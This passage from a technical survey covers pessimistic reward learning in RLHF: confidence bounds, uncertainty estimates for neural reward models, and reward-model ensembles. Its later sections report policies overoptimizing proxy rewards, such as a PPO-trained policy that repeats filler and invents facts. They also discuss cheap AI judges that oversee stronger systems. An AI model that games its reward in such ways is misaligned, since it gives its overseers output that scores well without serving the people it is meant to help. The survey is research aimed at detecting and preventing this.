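Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their hard problems have $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. Annotators often compare the second response with the third, but rarely the first with the third. For each prompt, the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and there are too few comparisons to tell which. The rewards in these problems are close together, so the lower bound does not show whether the factor $1/\gamma$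 is necessary.

### Four responses that defeat plain maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues separate the two methods with a problem that has four responses, labelled A to D here. The true parameter is $-1$ for the first feature and $0.1$ for the second. They add a third feature, zero for every response, only to satisfy a normalization. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between A and B, one is between B and C, and none include D, the best response.

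The reward of B is one point below that of C, so an annotator prefers B with probability 27%. If the annotator does prefer B, the only evidence about the first feature suggests that it is good. Maximum likelihood then makes its value as large as the limit on $\theta$ permits, because a higher value always makes a single win more likely. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this, since both have the first feature. The table shows such a case with 10,000 comparisons, $f = 0.03$ and C as the reference.

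| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Plain maximum likelihood picks A and loses one point, while pessimistic MLE picks D. Nobody compared D with anything, but it differs from C only in the second feature, which the comparisons of A with B measure well.

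Zhu and colleagues conclude that plain maximum likelihood has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size $n > 1$. They argue one step of the proof, about the comparisons of A with B, only for $n > 500$, but the result does not depend on that step. Whenever the estimate for the first feature is positive, either A or B has the highest estimated reward, and the loss is at least 1. In small samples, the limit on $\theta$ can occasionally make the estimate negative even though B won, but the probability of this is at most about 2%. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every $n \geq 2$.

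They also simulated this problem 100 times at each sample size, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The estimation error, weighted by $\Sigma$, went to zero, but the policy from plain maximum likelihood did not improve. The weight on the first feature is only $1/n$, so even a large error in that feature adds little to the weighted error. The loss of pessimistic MLE did shrink with more comparisons.

This result depends heavily on using C as the reference. B appears in every comparison, so the rule of thumb would make B the reference. The lower bounds on the lead over B are then 0.07 for A, −4.36 for C and −4.26 for D. Pessimistic MLE picks A and loses a point. It would still pick A if the annotator had correctly preferred C, because one comparison is not enough to overcome the penalty. With B as the reference, the pessimistic method does worse on average than plain maximum likelihood.

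The theorem still holds, because D is poorly covered relative to B. The comparisons show that A is a little better than B and that D is a little better than C, but they give almost no information about which pair is better, so pessimism chooses from the pair that contains the reference. The example is good evidence against trusting a feature's value after one comparison. It is weaker evidence that pessimism finds the best response, because pessimism found it here due to the reference coming from the better pair.

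### Why the numerical bound is useless

An annotator's choice is most informative when either answer is likely. If one response wins with probability $p$, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and close to zero for an obvious one. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest value that this product can take:

$$\frac1\gamma = 2 + e^{m} + e^{-m},$$

where $m$ is the largest possible difference between two rewards. Zhu and colleagues state their main lemma with $m = LB$, so $1/\gamma$ is about 150 at $LB = 5$ and 22,000 at $LB = 10$. But two rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$, and the proof of the lemma uses this larger range. The constant is then already 22,000 at $LB = 5$, and it is about 485 million at $LB = 10$.

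Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, an open language model. With 100,000 comparisons, $LB = 5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0$ and $C = 1$, the multiplier $f$ is about 4,500 with the larger constant and 30 with the smaller one, although no two rewards can differ by more than 10. Reducing $f$ to 1 would take two trillion comparisons with the larger constant and 93 million with the smaller one. The penalty multiplies $f$ by the coverage term, whose root mean square over the recorded pairs is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$.

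Most of this excess comes from assuming that every comparison is as uninformative as possible. The usual statistical alternative is the Fisher information, which Liu and colleagues write out for this model. It weights each comparison by its own $p(1-p)$. If the favourite had a 75% chance of winning in every comparison, the corresponding multiplier would be about 0.5 instead of 4,500. Using the Fisher information this way is a large-sample approximation without the theorem's guarantee, and the coverage term can still make the penalty large.

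Computing such a margin also requires counting the data correctly. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, annotators ranked several responses at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, but they are not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this procedure in which $n$ is the number of rankings. Counting the six pairs as independent comparisons would shrink the margin by a factor of 2.4 without justification. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in large samples, fitting whole rankings at once gives more accurate estimates than splitting them into pairs.

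### Reward models that are not linear

In practice, developers usually train a reward model's features along with its last layer. Zhu and colleagues leave a valid confidence bound for this case as an open problem. They prove a version of the estimation bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it has an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward function curves as its parameters change. This term does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave open how to remove it.

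Even with fixed features, the theorem assumes that some $\theta$ gives the true reward. Suppose people like longer answers up to a page and dislike them beyond that, but the only feature is the number of words. More comparisons shrink the ellipsoid around the best-fitting straight line, so the method can assign little uncertainty to a reward that is wrong for long answers. The same happens if annotators want different things and the model assumes that they share one reward.

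Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest approximations such as conservative Q-learning, or adding pessimism during policy training. They regard InstructGPT's regularization, which keeps the policy close to the original model, as an example of adding pessimism during training, and say their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for it. But a KL penalty does not depend on the comparisons, so it works as a substitute only to the extent that the comparisons cover the original model's likely responses well. Later theoretical work examines whether KL regularization can make pessimism unnecessary.

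### Comparing whole sequences

People can also compare *trajectories*, complete sequences of states and actions. For these, Zhu and colleagues add up the features along each trajectory and use the differences between the sums. Computing a policy's average features then requires the transition probabilities. This is easy for text, because the next state is the text so far plus the new word or word fragment. But the sums can differ more as trajectories get longer, so $1/\gamma$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

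Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of a linear reward. They start from any class of reward functions that contains the true one, including functions that score a trajectory only as a whole. Instead of an ellipsoid, they use the likelihood itself to decide what is plausible:

$$\mathcal R = \Big\{r : \ell(r) \ge \max_{r'}\ell(r') - \zeta\Big\}, \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r] - \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[r]\Big).$$

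Here $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons under $r$, and the tolerance $\zeta$ grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. The second expectation is over a reference distribution of trajectories, which replaces the reference vector.

Their guarantee depends on a concentrability coefficient for comparisons. This is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of the error in the comparator's lead over the reference divided by the typical error in the recorded differences. If the comparator is the reference itself, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the reference with probability $1-\delta$. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the distributions that produced the recorded trajectories as the reference. The choice is then less arbitrary, and the learned policy is very probably no worse than that part of the data. In the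 four-response problem, though, this guarantees only a policy about as good as A or B.

The guarantee also has a factor like $1/\gamma$, and the optimization is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest making it practical by replacing the strict limit on the likelihood with a penalty. If the transition probabilities are unknown, they also build a confidence set for those and take the worst case over both sets.

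### Covering each step is not enough

When the data contain a reward for every step, it is enough for each action of the best policy to be common in the data at its own step. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not enough when the data are comparisons of whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

For example, suppose half of the recorded lunches were soup followed by pasta, and the other half were salad followed by curry. Staff compare whole lunches and, on average, like both equally. Soup may be better than salad by a point and curry better than pasta by a point, which would make soup with curry the best lunch. But both differences could equally be reversed, which would make it the worst. Although each dish appears in half of the data, no number of comparisons between these two lunches can distinguish the two cases. Separate ratings for each course would distinguish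 them.

Zhan and colleagues therefore use the ratio of whole-trajectory frequencies when the reward class is unrestricted. If the data contain the comparator's action half the time at each of ten steps, independently, the ratio is 2 per step but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for the trajectory. A restricted class can require much less coverage. For example, if the reward is linear and the menus vary enough, comparisons of whole lunches can reveal the value of each dish.

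Another option is to ask people to compare single actions, but they must then judge each action by the total reward that would follow if all later actions were optimal. Zhu and colleagues find pessimism difficult here because the comparisons give a confidence bound only for the values under the best policy, while a pessimistic method needs one for every policy it considers. Zhan and colleagues' solution for this case has no penalty and picks the action with the highest estimate. Their guarantee requires that near-ties between actions be rare and that the data cover the best policy. In practice, one of the two actions in each comparison should also come from a distribution that includes every available action. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the theory of offline learning from preferences as relatively limited.

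### Learning from people who plan ahead

Sometimes the data contain no explicit comparisons, only a record of what someone chose. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study this case with a model from econometrics called *dynamic discrete choice*. The person chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_b(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

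The value $Q(s,a)$ includes the immediate reward and the later rewards the person expects, discounted at each step by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the constant in pessimistic MLE.) A person with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the immediate reward. The choices look partly random because the person also responds to influences the learner cannot see.

Li and colleagues' method first estimates $Q$ from the choices by maximum likelihood. It then recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q$, using a regression over the recorded transitions. Finally, it runs pessimistic value iteration on this reward. The penalty is the usual one for linear features, with a larger multiplier because the reward is also an estimate.

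Choices reveal only differences between actions in the same state, so the level of $Q$ is again unknown. Li and colleagues set the level by assuming that one particular action has a value of 0 in every state. This is riskier than subtracting a reference from all responses, because the learner uses the level at the next state to work out the reward for getting there. Suppose the action is going home, and it is worth one point more at the harbour than elsewhere. The learner then values the harbour one point too low and sets the reward for turning towards it $\gamma$ points too high. The two errors cancel if $\gamma = 1$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, a plan that goes through the harbour looks half a point worse than it is, and more data will not correct the error.

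Li and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and the data cover the best policy, the suboptimality shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as it does with observed rewards. But their bound has an additional factor of $|\mathcal A|\,e^H$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With five actions and ten steps, this factor is about 110,000, and the amount of data required for a given guarantee grows with its square. They leave open whether a better method or analysis could reduce the factor.

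## Measuring how uncertain a neural reward model is

Pessimistic MLE needs fixed features, and the margin that its theorem guarantees is too wide to use. Developers who train a neural reward model instead estimate an uncertainty $u(x,y)$ for each response and subtract a multiple of it from the score:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,u(x,y).$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 3, but their true rewards are 2 and 0.5. The penalty corrects the ranking only if it is more than a point larger for the second answer. The uncertainty measure $u$ therefore has to be large where the reward model overrates a response and small where it is right. Underrated responses matter less because optimization rarely selects them. No measure can show whether a particular score is too high or too low (if it could, we would simply correct the score), so $u$ can only estimate how large the error is likely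 to be.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about a fixed quantity, and more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the variation in people's judgements that remains however much data there is. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two English jokes and 500 prefer each. Nobody can predict the next annotator's choice, but the jokes' rewards are almost certainly close. If one joke is in Welsh and the training comparisons contain no Welsh, the reward model may also predict an even split, but the true preference could be strong in either direction. A penalty for uncertainty should apply only to the Welsh joke.

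*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty measures, separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with a standard formula. The variance of an annotator's choice is the variance of the predicted probability $p$ across all plausible reward models (the epistemic part) plus the average of $p(1-p)$ (the aleatoric part). If every plausible model predicts 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, the parts are 0.16 and 0.09. The average prediction and the total variance are the same in both cases, so neither is enough to decide whether a penalty is appropriate.

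Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response's reward is a fixed number and all the randomness is in the annotator's choice, so uncertainty about the reward is entirely epistemic.

### Disagreement between reward models

The most common measure is the standard deviation of scores across a *reward model ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copy one pretrained network several times, give each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tune the whole copy on human comparisons. They also randomly weight each comparison by 2 or 0, separately for each copy, so that the copies train on different data.

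Training and scoring with a full ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute as with one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that all members have to stay in memory during policy training, which pushes developers towards smaller and less accurate reward models. The members also start from the same pretrained network, so they may inherit the same errors. Reward models that do equally well on familiar data can score a trained policy's responses very differently, and *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* finds that these differences depend heavily on the random seed used in pretraining.

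A design that takes less compute freezes one network and trains several small output layers, or heads, on its features. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. With 4,096 features, the heads have about 11 million parameters in total, while the network they share has billions. An extra training term keeps each head close to its own random starting point. The heads agree where the comparisons determine the reward, because the comparisons outweigh this term there, but they stay different elsewhere. If the network gives two responses the same features, though, every head gives them the same score, even if only one contains an error.

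*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the network's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. Zhai and colleagues (2023) train an ensemble of LoRA reward models with an additional term that keeps them diverse. This saves memory, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each response still needs a separate pass through the network for every member. The members again share their pretrained weights.

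All three designs need a correction for the unknown level of the rewards. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that this level can differ between members for any prompt, even if they agree about everything that people compared. Three members might score two answers at 1 and 0, 3 and 2, and 8 and 7. Each puts the first answer one point ahead, but their scores for it have a standard deviation of 3.6. These offsets also hide real disagreement, because if another response adds independent disagreement with a standard deviation of 1, the total rises only to $\sqrt{13+1} = 3.7$.

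One remedy is to measure disagreement about the difference in reward between a response and a reference response to the same prompt. Another is to add a training term that pushes the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* calls adding this term a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

### A variance from the last layer

The last layer of a reward model is usually linear, so its score is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's feature vector. If we treat the features as fixed, one trained network is enough to estimate the uncertainty in $\theta$. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the distribution of plausible values of $\theta$ with a normal distribution centred on the best fit. The sharper the peak of the likelihood, the narrower this distribution. The variance of the reward is then

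$$u(x,y)^2 = \phi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

Here $z_i$ is again the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. Apart from scaling, this is the squared width of the earlier confidence ellipsoid in the direction $\phi$. Once the inverse matrix has been computed, each response takes about 17 million multiplications for 4,096 features, which is negligible compared with the billions a 7-billion-parameter network needs per token. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* applies a Bayesian treatment to LoRA weights, which allows for uncertainty in more than the last layer.

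*RewardUQ* leaves the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ out of $\Sigma$ so that the matrix is easy to update when new comparisons arrive. Since the weights are at most 0.25, this makes $u$ too small by at least a factor of two in well-covered directions, and $\beta$ has to be larger to compensate.

Zhang and colleagues build the matrix from the features of single responses instead of differences, which can make a direction look well covered even when the compared responses never differ along it. For example, suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that each of 100 comparisons pairs an English answer that has a source with one that doesn't. With differences, the uncertainty about the value of being in English is 1, all of it from the prior. With single responses, it is 0.10, because all 200 answers are in English.

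The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, and even then the bound on the error includes an additional constant. The more practical weakness is that every version of this formula takes the network's features as given. If none of them represents whether a citation is genuine, the variance can be small even for an answer that cites an invented source.

### Noise and narrow margins

Some reward models output two numbers per response, a mean and a variance. Training treats each reward as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, such as the disagreement between people who love puns and people who hate them. This method requires only one extra output. But the variance does not shrink with more data, and it need not be large for an unfamiliar response, because it is also a prediction by the same network.

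The variance is also hard to estimate from comparisons, because increasing it has almost the same effect as shrinking the lead of one response over the other. If one response leads by one point and the rewards have no noise, annotators prefer it 73% of the time. They also prefer it 73% of the time if it leads by two points and each reward has a standard deviation of about 2. Distinguishing these cases requires combining many comparisons and making correct assumptions about the noise.

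The margin between two scores measures how evenly the reward model expects annotators to split. It takes no extra computation, and some developers treat a narrow margin as a sign of uncertainty. But the margin for the two English jokes is close to zero even though their rewards are well known. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the muddled tornado answer had a wide margin over "A sponge" because the proxy's score was badly wrong, so a penalty on narrow margins would have missed the error.

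### Does disagreement track error?

Gleave and Irving tested full ensembles on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They first used disagreement among the members to choose which comparisons to label, taking the one with the most disagreement from each random batch of 16 until they had 4,096. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

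This could have happened because the comparisons were all about equally informative, so the researchers also measured the errors directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each test comparison, they computed the variance of the ensemble members' predictions and the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the truth.

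The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation. Reweighting the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. They speculate that thousands of members might be enough.

A correlation of 0.36 is better than it seems, because even a perfect measure of uncertainty gives only the typical size of an error. If the errors were normally distributed and their standard deviations differed by a factor of 2.7 across the middle two thirds of cases, the exact standard deviation would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the size of the error. Nobody knows how much the true standard deviations varied in this test, so the test doesn't show how far the ensemble was from the best possible measure. The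 test also covered only one kind of task and networks of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. For example, when it predicted a 70% chance that annotators would prefer a summary, they chose that summary about 70% of the time. Because this measures only the average prediction, it does not show that disagreement among the ensemble's members is useful.

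Zhang and colleagues report a better result for their last-layer formula. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, ran PPO without a KL penalty, and scored samples from every tenth step. The formula's uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily on the summarization data, and five such models did no better. Because the samples come from all of training, any measure that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point would show some of this relation. The experiment is good evidence that the formula detects this drift, but weaker evidence that it can pick out overrated responses within a batch.

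### The 2026 comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions: 20 heads on a frozen network, eight LoRA members, the last-layer formula, and *dropout*, which recomputes the reward 20 times with random features switched off. The networks are open Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though LoRA and dropout took too much compute to run above 4 billion. Some runs start from the general-purpose models and others from Skywork versions already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The three training sets have about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test is RewardBench, a collection of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning.

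Each method gives an interval around every reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, and $T$ and $F$ are the shares of comparisons on which the model is confidently right and confidently wrong, the methods' ranking score is

$$\frac{T}{a+0.2(1-a)} - \frac{F}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

No method scored highest in every setting. The starting network and its size mattered most. The last-layer formula had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest training set. Both methods depend on frozen features and gained a lot from starting with a Skywork model. With a general-purpose starting model, LoRA and dropout did better. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

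The advice to start from a network already trained as a reward model is sound, although the benefit may come largely from the 26 million extra pairs. The ranking is a poor guide to which uncertainty measure suits pessimism. A reward model with 80% accuracy that is confident on half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones scores 0.37. The same model with no uncertainty estimate counts as confident on everything and scores 0.40. For pessimism, avoiding confident errors would usually matter more than this 0.03 difference.

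To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. This error was typically below 0.10. For the bounds, it counts only the amount by which a lower bound exceeds the observed frequency. This second error was typically below 0.04, and below 0.01 for two representative models, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter network.

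A small value of the second measure does not show that the intervals are wide in the right places, because very wide intervals would give zero and intervals of zero width would give exactly half of the first error. *RewardUQ* also deliberately leaves out policy training, so it does not test whether a better score leads to better responses.

### Five members give a rough estimate

With few members, the disagreement is itself a noisy estimate. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the relative error of the estimated variance for $K$ members with normally distributed scores:

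$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}.$$

If the ensemble members' reward predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the variance estimated from them is 71% of the true variance with five members and 32% with 20. Reducing it to 10% takes 201 members. If the true variance is 1, an estimate from five members has a 90% chance of falling between about 0.18 and 2.4.

Optimization makes this worse. Suppose 100 responses have the same estimated reward and the same true uncertainty. The response on which the five members happen to agree most closely gets the highest penalized score, and their standard deviation on that response is typically about a quarter of the true value. The penalty is therefore subject to the same selection effect as the reward it is supposed to correct. The last-layer formula avoids this particular noise because it computes the variance directly instead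 of estimating it from a few draws.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between ensemble members can only reveal errors that differ between them. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, every member learns to reward length. Suppose five members each overrate a padded answer by about two points, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean score still leaves the answer overrated by about 1.8 points.

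Suppose an ensemble has $K$ members, each member's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The expected variance across the ensemble is $1-\rho$, while the variance of the average score's error is $\rho + (1-\rho)/K$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and five members, the ensemble's standard deviation is about 0.32 and the typical error of its average is 0.96. Adding members makes the estimate of the standard deviation more precise but hardly reduces the error of the average.

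$\rho$ is probably highest for errors that come from the labels or the pretrained network, such as a preference for long responses or a confident tone. A larger $\beta$ would be enough if $\rho$ were the same for all responses, but no $\beta$ can correct an error on which the members agree exactly. The last-layer formula doesn't reveal such errors either.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

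Uncertainty estimates have uses besides penalties. Xu and colleagues use one to decide when to ask a stronger language model, which reasons at length before judging two responses. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect small errors despite differences in style, a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 78.9% of the time but is far too slow to judge every response in training.

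The reward model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference between their rewards, so the unknown absolute level of the rewards doesn't matter. It computes the uncertainty with a version of the last-layer formula that keeps the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$. A constraint on the network also makes its features reflect how far an input is from the training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the stronger judge decides; otherwise the system uses the reward model's prediction. Policy training can use these differences because algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt don't need absolute rewards.

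Xu and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. With the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the most uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy and better policies than sending random pairs, though random choice is a weak baseline. Routing is easier than penalizing because it needs only a rough ordering of the pairs, not an uncertainty on the same scale as the reward, and a needless call only wastes time and money. The stronger judge also supplies new information, which a penalty cannot. Routing still misses errors where the reward model is confident.

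*RewardUQ*'s calibration tests matter here too, because the threshold is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates it uses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about cheap AI judges that oversee stronger systems and refer difficult cases for further guidance. It warns that a general-purpose language model used as a judge is not automatically well calibrated.

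### Checks before using a penalty

The most informative test of an uncertainty estimate uses the responses that optimization selects. A developer can take the highest-scoring of many samples, or responses from a partly trained policy, and have people compare them with ordinary ones. The estimated uncertainty should be higher for the responses that the reward model overrated. Testing on held-out comparisons from the original data is easier but provides little evidence about unfamiliar responses. Checking the result within each prompt also helps, because differences in difficulty between prompts can create a correlation between uncertainty and error.

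A useful control is to shuffle the penalties among the responses to each prompt. If training with shuffled penalties works as well as training with the real ones, the benefit does not come from knowing which responses have uncertain rewards. The uncertainty penalty should also work better than penalties based on response length or on improbability under the reference policy.

One can check an ensemble's uncertainty estimates by splitting its members into two groups and comparing the estimates from each. If the groups rank the responses differently by uncertainty, the ensemble has too few members. Even if they agree, the estimates may be wrong, since both groups may share the same errors.

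To look for shared errors, a developer can plant known faults in responses, such as padding, invented sources or a confident tone in a wrong answer. If the score rises and the uncertainty doesn't, a larger $\beta$ will not help, and the reward model needs new comparisons that target the fault.

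## Training a policy on an ensemble's lower bound

Policy training needs one number for each response, so a developer with five reward models has to combine their five scores. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. If $R_1,\dots,R_k$ are the members' scores for a response and $\bar R$ is their average, the rules are

$$\underbrace{\bar R}_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \underbrace{\min_i R_i}_{\text{worst-case}}, \qquad \underbrace{\bar R - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (R_i-\bar R)^2}_{\text{uncertainty-weighted}}.$$

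*Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score from any model in the ensemble. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the ensemble's variance from its mean score. The result replaces the single reward model's score in the training objective, which may also include a KL penalty. The rules can disagree completely, as in this example of three answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.1 × variance |
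|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | **2.6** | 1 | 1.58 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | **2** | 2.00 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | **2.26** |

The mean ignores disagreement between the scores, so one very high score is enough to put A first. The minimum rules out C because of a single low score, even if that score is the mistaken one. The variance rule picks C here, but it picks B for any $\lambda$ above 0.28.

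Worst-case optimization has no $\lambda$ to tune, although the number of ensemble members has a similar effect. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. In the variance rule, the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ has to be halved to keep the same ranking. A value that works for one set of reward models may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

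### Five reward models and a simulated annotator

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of these rules for language models. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better one. In the main experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators. They used these labels to train ensembles of five reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters per model. The members of an ensemble were trained on the same data in different orders and started with different output layers, but the rest of each model started as a copy of the same pretrained network.

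With best-of-n and noisy labels, the gold score under the mean of five 44-million-parameter models eventually fell. Under the two penalized rules it did not fall, up to $n = 12{,}500$. All three rules ended about 75% above the average single reward model, or about 30% above it without label noise. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a gold score is arbitrary. The paper's appendix gives a more useful measure, the share of prompts on which the ensemble's policy beat that of a single reward model:

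| Method and reward model size (25% label noise) | Mean | Variance rule, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% improvement corresponds to a 58% win rate. Most of the gain in best-of-n came from averaging. The penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points there, and 7 or 8 points under PPO.

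Best-of-n also applied only mild optimization pressure. Even 12,500 samples per prompt correspond to a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. Without label noise, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe in this range, so its absence there is weak evidence that the penalty works.

PPO can move a policy much further. With no KL penalty, both penalized rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these ensemble rules stopped the decline in gold score without a notable loss of quality, and the score stayed stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which held the policy back so much that its final gold score was clearly lower.

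The variance penalty appears to have worked by keeping the policy among responses on which the members roughly agreed. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew during PPO by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized the mean, but by only 20% under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.1$. An ensemble of four members did about as well as one of five in most cases, and noticeably better than one of three.

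When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The four sample answers produced with the penalized rules, two from best-of-n and two from PPO, avoided this repetition but still contained invented facts. They put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away.

### Different seeds for pretraining

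In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether copies of one pretrained network are too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and one of an assistant's replies. In the third, the reward measured whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

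The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data but gave different scores to the responses that optimization selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and reward models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35. Checking only with models that shared its pretraining would have revealed less than half of the 0.53-point gap.

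Combining the members' scores required the training term described earlier, which keeps them at a common level. Without it, the minimum would usually come from the member that gives the lowest scores overall to a prompt's responses, and the ensemble would rank those responses much as that member does.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 experiments on the summaries, the outputs chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The mean of five models with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and the mean of five with different pretraining seeds reached 90.0%. With different pretraining seeds, more conservative rules did worse than the mean, reaching 89.5% when subtracting one standard deviation and 88.3% when taking the minimum. On this task, the conservative rules slightly beat the mean only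 with smaller reward models. Varying the pretraining seed instead of the fine-tuning seed made more difference than changing the rule for combining the models.

PPO was again a harder test for the ensembles. The next table gives the larger reward model's scores for summarization policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation |
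|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 | −0.96 |

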